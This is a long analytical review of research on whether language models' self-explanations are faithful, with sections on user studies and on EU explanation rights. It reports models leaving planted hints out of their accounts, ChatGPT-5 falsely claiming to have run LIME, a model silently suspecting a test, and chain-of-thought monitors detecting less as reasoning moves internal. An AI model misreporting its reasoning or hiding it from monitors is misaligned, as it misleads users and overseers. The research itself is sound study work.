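A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than one who also reads the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a final answer that gives little more than the chosen option doesn't include reasons of any kind, and a keyword count can't distinguish brevity from concealment.

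*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted fragments of reasoning into the model's chain of thought that told it to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some fragments gave a mild reason and others an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans. The fragments affected the outputs, but the models did not disclose this. A chain of thought can therefore affect an answer even when the explanation that follows is unfaithful.

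These experiments leave little doubt that models' accounts often omit real causes. The percentages are less informative about other situations, because a hint that gives away the answer takes hardly any computation to use, which makes it especially easy for a model to use without writing it down. Omissions also occur without planted hints. When Karvonen and colleagues searched for odd behaviour in models that reason in writing, they found many cases whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning, including some where that reasoning was unfaithful.

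### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different objection to hint experiments: they work only while hints change models' answers, so there is less to measure as models improve. Hints still work on open-weight models, where Young's changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The paper also objects that tests for omissions ignore any useful information an explanation does contain.

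The study therefore measured simulatability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. It covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, and explained its answers. Another language model, the predictor, saw one question with the first model's answer and predicted that model's answer to a similar question. It did this once without the explanation and once with it.

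The researchers used five predictor models and 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Except in a set of driving dilemmas, both questions came from real records, because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense.

The researchers then calculated the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

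NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, its errors fall from 30 in 100 to 22. The gain is the share of errors removed, which is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.27. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 12 predictions and made four correct ones wrong.

Explanations raised predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports positive results from a related study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used human as well as model predictors.

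The NSG varied widely around the averages. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, which included the case where models swerved after a change in the pedestrians' genders. Depending on the model, the study classed between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong even after seeing the explanation. Very small models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

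In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing sex, race or age made no difference. The failures therefore didn't cluster around sensitive subjects, where developers train models to avoid appearing biased. This suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing complicated criteria, though the driving dilemmas fit that account less well.

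Random variation explains some of the remaining errors, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that doesn't always give the same answer. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest possible score for each. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 35.6%, against an estimated maximum of 77.8%, and Gemma-3-27B had 34.9%, against 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

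### Whose knowledge is in the explanation?

An explanation can improve predictions without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it, because a predictor might benefit from any sensible discussion of heart disease. To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the three leading GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, the models' own explanations were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better.

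The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Seeing its own chain of thought can't be the whole explanation for a model's advantage, because the Gemma models, which don't write one, had an advantage too. The finding counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's argument, because an explanation unconnected to the process that produced the answer should do no better than an outsider's.

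The same results also show that the advantage is small. In each family, other models' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so another capable model that saw only the question and the answer could have supplied most of what a predictor learned. The rest need not come from introspection, meaning a model's inspection of its earlier computation, because running the same weights again on the same patient would tend to produce the same priorities.

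Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, once using data about the model itself and once using data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. These were small models answering yes or no after special training, so the result doesn't directly contradict the advantage found in the larger models, but it makes a general claim about self-knowledge harder to support.

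Patient records may also be unusually easy to use for self-explanation, because each one has a short list of named features and a model's explanation can list some of them as important. Gemma's mistake about randomNum, by contrast, came from the names of two parameters, which nobody would list as a criterion for reading code.

Even if an explanation greatly improves predictions of a model's answers, it may not describe how the model produced them. A model might answer "heart disease" whenever a record contains the phrase "exercise-induced angina", but explain that the patient's heart seems to get too little blood under strain. A predictor who reads this would correctly expect a different answer for a patient without angina, even though the model never reasoned about blood supply. Conversely, a true statement that age mattered won't improve predictions if the predictor had already assumed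 it did.

An NSG above zero is therefore evidence that the explanation carries information about how the model behaves on similar inputs. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a lender's model would treat a slightly different applicant the same way, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model followed a forbidden line of reasoning. The study also gave the models no reason to misrepresent their criteria, and it leaves open what would happen if they had one.

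### Do the tests suit the explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, the position paper from July 2026, argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. It gives three reasons, each tied to one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

- A model can give different answers and explanations on different runs, so a single run proves little.
- Small changes that leave the meaning alone, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
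- Removing words from an input may not remove what the model relies on. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has gone, or refuse to answer because the text looks strange.

Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, in which case the user gets an explanation of a decision the model would not otherwise have made.

These are good reasons to distrust a test that deletes a few words and runs the model once, but better experiments can address most of them. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt, which accounts for variation between runs. Comparing an edit with a harmless rewording would separate the edit's effect from general sensitivity to the prompt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mostly avoids unnatural inputs by using real records. The position paper sets simulatability aside, so its criticisms don't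 settle whether that study's findings hold.

The paper proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. A doctor could treat them as arguments for and against a diagnosis, without assuming that they describe the model's reasoning. Sarkar makes a similar suggestion, and would have a chat assistant state that it cannot explain its own behaviour before offering such arguments. This use is sensible, but it doesn't replace tests of faithfulness. The paper itself accepts that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

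*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of record matching, reports the least favourable results. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B whether two records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, described the same thing. The models also had to score the importance of each part of the records and propose an edit that would reverse their answer. The researchers tested three styles of prompt on ten datasets.

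The scores changed with the prompt. Kendall's tau between rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Removing the fields ranked as important in the self-explanations reduced the models' accuracy more slowly than removing fields chosen by established post-hoc methods. On the researchers' measure, where lower is better, self-explanations scored 0.15 to 0.32 and the post-hoc methods scored below 0.1. The models' proposed edits to whole fields reversed the answer 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the post-hoc methods.

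This comparison favors the post-hoc methods, which find their explanations by altering the records and running the model again. The researchers tested the explanations in the same way. One method, CERTA, keeps copying in values from another record until the answer changes, so its perfect score on the second test is not surprising. A model that explains itself gets no such trial runs. The post-hoc methods are still better for a user deciding which explanation to trust, but the result doesn't show how much the models could report about themselves if they could experiment too.

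The self-explanations were still useful as a starting point. Teofili and colleagues used them to choose which parts of the records a post-hoc method should examine. The resulting explanations were almost as faithful as those from the full search and took a tenth to a hundredth as many tokens.

The models' answers cast more doubt on the self-explanations when the researchers asked how each model had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME, and gave the formula for weighting the altered copies. It can't have done this, because LIME requires many separate runs of the model and there had been only one. In some responses, it said the numbers were placeholders. Llama named a variety of methods, from word similarity to "lexicographic distance". Claude described a simple rule that counts agreeing fields for a match and differing fields against it, and said it had not run LIME.

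Claude's answer is more believable, but the researchers didn't check whether its scores followed the rule. ChatGPT-5's answer is what we would expect from Sarkar's argument. The model was trained on descriptions of how such scores are normally produced, and it wrote the kind of text that usually follows the question. Questions about procedure seem to cause this failure much more than questions about which features matter, perhaps because running the same weights again can recover which features the model prioritizes but not the steps it followed.

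### Training models to report their influences

Developers might be able to train models to explain themselves better, but the training requires correct explanations, which differ from model to model. A word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a deletion method to find the word in each text whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's prediction, and trained the model to name that word. They also trained models to blank out the word themselves or replace it with one that would reverse the prediction. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the change it implied altered the prediction.

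Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation. On a sentiment task, the larger of two Tulu-2 models improved from 14.0% to 25.5% at naming the important word and from 30.3% to 59.5% at replacing it. The 25.5% should be compared with about 30% for the words found by deletion, which often failed to change the prediction because other words in the text supported the same label. A model trained this way learns to imitate a deletion score, so it also misses the importance of words that can stand in for each other.

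In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and inserting "secretly" changes the likely motive from helpfulness to taking credit. They rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't.

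In hint experiments, a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every hint. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6, whereas a model that mentions every insertion scores zero.

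Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset the model hadn't trained on. Checks found no sign of cheating, such as copying large parts of the question. But the skill transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. Llama showed some transfer from inserted words to inserted opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed none in either direction. The models may have learned to recognise a particular kind of insertion, a much narrower skill than reporting what influenced them.

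The same study found that recognising an influence and reporting it are separate skills. Ordinary supervised training taught the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still had trouble mentioning the insertions they could identify when they explained their answers.

Karvonen and colleagues got broader transfer by training on varied behaviours from real prompts. Models trained to predict the effect of an edit also improved on planted hints, which were not in their training. They did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model given the same conversations. Training models to write open explanations worked less well. Accuracy at attributing an answer to a hint rose from 59% to 68% for a very large Qwen model but did not improve for an 8-billion-parameter one. On other behaviours, the new explanations helped weak predictors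 but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often false.

That outcome is a reason to be wary of training on explanations that look right. It also fits an earlier result that Karvonen and colleagues cite, in which Hase and Potts's training method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on more general questions. Reporting only the first figure would give a very misleading impression of the method.

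### When less of the reasoning is in writing

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that hard problems force a model to use it. That argument weakens as models learn to work out more before they write anything. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2's improvement at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's finding that a monitor can detect less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

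In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought. They worry that a model that could plan at length without writing out its reasoning would leave monitors with little to read. Its reasoning might also become harder to understand, since human text would no longer constrain it.

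Rates of acknowledgement measured on models from 2025 or early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to later ones. The change also affects what a reader can infer from a chain that mentions nothing suspicious. If a problem is far too long for the network to solve internally, the written steps must include much of the work, but if the network could have solved it without writing, the chain might omit the deciding factor even if every sentence in it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, found signs in Claude's activations that it suspected a test it hadn't mentioned. A reader can check a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again, but when the model leaves a reason out, the chain doesn't show the reader what to change.

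## Do explanations help the people who use them?

Researchers who test explanations on people measure at least four outcomes: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they make better decisions with its help, how much they trust it, and whether they notice its mistakes. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Without explanations, a user accepts 45 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 40 wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 55 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones. The user makes 65 correct judgements in both cases, but with explanations accepts 85 answers instead of 65 and catches half as many mistakes.

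### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They showed 32 undergraduates the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews and one that classified people's incomes from personal details. In one test, participants saw an input, the network's output and a changed version of the input, and predicted the output for the changed version, first without an explanation and then with one. In the other, they studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The networks were wrong on half of the items, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the right answers.

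On film reviews, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs without explanations. None of the five explanation methods changed this by more than four percentage points, but the margins of error were between 9 and 13 points, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Among the ten combinations of method and data, the only clear gain was on the income table, where LIME raised accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.014). That result needs repeating because it misses the threshold of 0.005 that a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would set.

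A true explanation can be useless for prediction. In one case, the network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for a rule that nearly guarantees the output, gave the single word "bittersweet" as its explanation. Participants then had to predict the output for a version that began "A teary film". The rule didn't help them, because the new version didn't contain "bittersweet", and a word can be enough to produce an output without being necessary for it.

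Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings gave little indication of which explanations helped. Large language models' explanations of themselves have since helped AI predictors, but a language model may get more from a paragraph of text than a student does from five weighted words.

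Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured what they called trust by asking people to predict which images a network would classify correctly. They divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool into nine groups. Five groups saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation and one saw only the network's predictions. The heatmaps made no significant difference. People did significantly better with explanations that named a concept, such as stripes, or showed what change would have altered the network's answer than with heatmaps. The paper's title is broader than its evidence, because the network classified only photographs of birds and none of the heatmaps came from the attention shares that Jain and Wallace had disputed.

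### Deciding with the model's help

Earlier studies reported that explanations helped people make more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the model alone would usually have done better. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model was right 87% of the time. In such a test, an explanation looks useful even if it only persuades people to accept the model's answers.

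Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people remained in each condition after screening. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

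On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the net effect was small. But on book reviews, accuracy rose by 5 points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. Human-written explanations didn't improve accuracy significantly either, although people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one version found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

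These explanations were highlighted phrases or one or two sentences of argument, whereas a large language model can write a full argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from such explanations on LSAT questions. The researchers gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 selected so that six were right and four were wrong.

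| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group scored above 60%, the score anyone would get by accepting every answer. Its members also corrected more of the model's mistakes, so the explanations did more than persuade people to accept its answers, but they still left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected mistakes, and at least one of the two is probably an error.

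The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people gave an answer, which they could change after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. But their confidence rose only after the explanation.

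The difference may depend on what the reader can check. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed for an argument about it, so a careful reader can check each step against the question. A paragraph about a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, had at most two sentences, and the longer ones from ChatGPT-5 may have given readers more to check. Cohen and colleagues didn't vary these things separately, so this is only a plausible reading of their results.

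### How length changes confidence

A longer explanation can also make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and each person saw 40. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by the chance that they gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

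People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about their reliability that the explanations mostly failed to convey.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with the bare statement. Yet they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, so the long explanations did not improve their scores and may have lowered them slightly.

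The wording mattered too, and "I am not sure" lowered confidence considerably. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't answer more questions correctly themselves. Most of them lacked the specialised knowledge to find the right answer after recognising a doubtful one.

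People's trust in an explanation also depends on whether they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put errors into chains of reasoning. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed, and missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a similar problem with an assistant that answers questions about a model. People who trusted the system more followed its advice more often, but were worse at keeping to their own answer when the advice was wrong.

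### Noticing the model's mistakes

A good experiment on detecting mistakes needs many wrong answers, scored separately from the right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, with 308 participants and an analysis registered in advance. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

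| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average accuracy on the two kinds of answer. People often accepted wrong answers even without support because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Asking a follow-up question is one of the simplest ways to find a mistake, but when Theta was right, adding an explanation cut the share of people likely to ask one from 71.4% to 28.2%.

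The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot supplies. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they did not. Part of that gap may be because more careful people chose to click.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally, in only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result fits the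 idea that people catch a mistake when the explanation gives them something to check.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made answers very hard to check by giving high-school graduates problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. The five groups had 25 people each.

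| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness". The figures weakly support this for the one-sided argument, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones. Their overall accuracy therefore rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, the same as for people who saw arguments for and against.

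People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of them. The 7-point improvement is about one standard error for such a comparison, so it could easily be due to chance. The method takes little effort, so it deserves a larger trial. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar with highlights for both labels, and it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

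Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Another model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not record how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. The reasoning traces may not be faithful either, but they came from the run that produced the answer. Someone choosing explanations by this rating would therefore have picked the kind least connected to the model's computation.

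### What researchers test and what practitioners report

Machine-learning research on explainability rarely includes experiments on people. For their ICML position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. Based on the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study.

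The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That sample is too small to support exact percentages, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for ordinary errors to explain. The count leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, so it describes only the machine-learning community.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Fifteen said that explanations had helped them significantly with their goals, and eleven said they had helped moderately. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and most of those eight had expected them to be correct because they matched what they already believed. Eighteen chose a method based on ease of use and good documentation,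 while ten cited rigorous research.

A survey like this can show that a problem exists and suggest what to study next, but it can't show how common the problem is. Even a random sample of 34 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. This sample wasn't random. 70.6% of the respondents worked at universities, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups of fifteen may or may not be the same people, but their answers don't contradict each other. A developer can use an explanation of unknown quality to find a bug, because the developer can then confirm that the bug exists. But people's feeling that an explanation helped them is weak evidence that it did, because ratings in several experiments did not track performance.

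Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to work on definitions, testable claims and evaluation with users before developing more methods. They respond to three objections. The first is that existing methods may be so flawed that it is too early to build foundations on them. They reply that foundations need not mean theorems about today's methods. The second is that developing new methods may bring useful results sooner, to which they answer that neglecting foundations wastes effort on dead ends. The third is that agreement on principles may emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where successful systems came before the theory. They respond that deep learning had clear measurements of progress, which explainability lacks.

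The comparison with deep learning is a good objection, and the reply is only partly convincing. Researchers can measure whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones without first agreeing on what an explanation is. Kim and colleagues measured this and found that adding links worked better than adding explanations. A similar benchmark could help researchers develop new methods for helping people judge answers. It would not help with faithfulness, since Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlights would pass it.

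### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation whether or not the explanation improves anyone's decisions. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a person subject to a significant automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case where a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

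The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

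In the terms used for explanation methods, this requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. A fluent account of reasons the model never used would fail, because the principles it describes must be those "actually applied".

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. If a decision significantly harms someone, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 will need to check the current timetable.

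Guo and colleagues argue that no current method can satisfy such rules for financial systems built on large language models. They examined six regulatory frameworks, from the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and an international body of central banks, and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". They cite the heavy computation needed for exact SHAP scores, the instability of LIME, and experiments in which only 1 of 426 biased outputs came with an explanation that acknowledged the bias. They want either major advances in interpretability or limits on where firms may use these models.

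Their evidence is a good reason to check a chatbot's own account of a refusal before sending it to applicants. The claim that no method can comply is harder to support. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applies SHAP to language models on structured loan data. A loan application may have only a dozen fields, and treating each field, rather than each token, as one input cuts exact SHAP to 4,096 runs of the model. That answers the objection about the amount of computation, though a SHAP score still doesn't show an applicant what would happen if one field changed.

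A counterfactual answers that question directly and comes closest to the court's suggestion. If a lender reruns the model with €300 less monthly debt and the refusal becomes an approval, the lender can truthfully say that the model approves the application with that change, however complicated the model is. But as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, a counterfactual is useless if it requires someone to change their age. A lender would have to search for changes the applicant could realistically make, and run the model several times if its answers vary.

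Article 86 may also require less insight into the model than Guo and colleagues assume, because it covers both the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could describe which data the system received, how much weight its staff gave the score and what they checked themselves. The bank would still need evidence about the model if the score was the main reason for refusing.

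Applicants have one advantage over the participants in most of these experiments, who had to judge answers to questions they found difficult. Applicants know their own income and debts. If an explanation lists a missed payment in March as a factor against them, and they made that payment, they can prove the mistake without understanding the model.

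## Are readable language models less accurate?

A lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using a model simple enough for applicants to follow. The usual objection is that such a model would make worse decisions. People who argue about this often confuse three claims: that readable models are less accurate today, that they must be, and that the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Benchmarks can measure how far behind readable models are now, but they can't show that the gap is unavoidable. Even if a hospital or court knew the exact gap, it would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model it can check.

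### Rudin's argument from many good models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case against the trade-off. In 2019 she argued that when data have meaningful features, simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, a draft paper in the philosophy of machine learning, recount her main example, in which three rules using only a defendant's age and number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a complex commercial model used in the American justice system.

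The opposite view goes back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires complex methods. Breiman also named the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this effect undermines his claim about complexity, because a large collection of good models will probably include some simple ones. She thinks Breiman missed this because the simple models of his day were linear models and crude decision trees, and computers couldn't yet search for better ones.

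In symbols, the Rashomon set is:

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f (a measure of its errors), f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is a small margin. If f* has a loss of 0.30 and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in F with a loss of up to 0.31. *Can we Agree?* (2023) uses the loss on the training data, so a model in the set could still do badly on new cases.

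*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked entrants to explain opaque models of loan default, assuming that no readable model would be as accurate. But a readable additive model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for logistic regression, 72.3% for boosted decision trees and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. These differences are about the same size as the variation between test samples. A single decision tree with seven leaves, found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%. The models relied on different variables, so reading any one of them would show what that model used, not what causes default, as with rankings of correlated features.

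A geometrical argument can show that a large Rashomon set has to contain a simple model, whereas similar scores on one dataset don't show this. The argument treats each model as a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the models differ. Suppose that every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one, and that several separate balls of radius δ, each centred on a complex model, fit inside the Rashomon set. Each ball then also contains a simple model, which must be nearly as accurate as the best because the whole ball lies inside the set. If four balls fit, the set contains at least four simple models.

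So the argument needs a Rashomon set wide enough to hold a ball, and simple models that come close to all the complex ones. Rudin and colleagues think noise often makes the set wide enough. Noise means that the outcome is partly random even when every input is known, as when two people have identical credit histories and only one repays. Noise makes the measured loss vary more between samples, so complex models more easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Developers respond by using simpler models, and a larger share of those then look about equally good.

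Sampling noise can hide small differences in accuracy. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a real advantage of one point would be hard to detect. At 99% accuracy, the standard error is only 0.3 points.

### Does the argument carry over to text?

Rudin doesn't claim that the lack of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy extends to language models. She describes vision and language as problems with little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and says that very complex networks dominate both. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), an August interview, she says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", partly, she thinks, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. In Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, another interview,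 she says there is no evidence of a trade-off in high-stakes settings but calls natural language processing the toughest frontier. Her April 2026 lecture, as reported in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), used examples from credit, the power grid and mammograms.

Rudin's reasoning may well apply to text as well as tables when the outcome is noisy, as when a hospital uses discharge letters to predict which patients will return within a month. Whether a patient returns is much more random than whether a film review is favourable.

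Predicting the next word is also noisy by Rudin's definition, because many words can follow the same text. But language models learn from trillions of words, and that much data makes even tiny differences between models measurable. With a million test cases instead of 1,000, the standard error at 72% accuracy falls below 0.05 percentage points.

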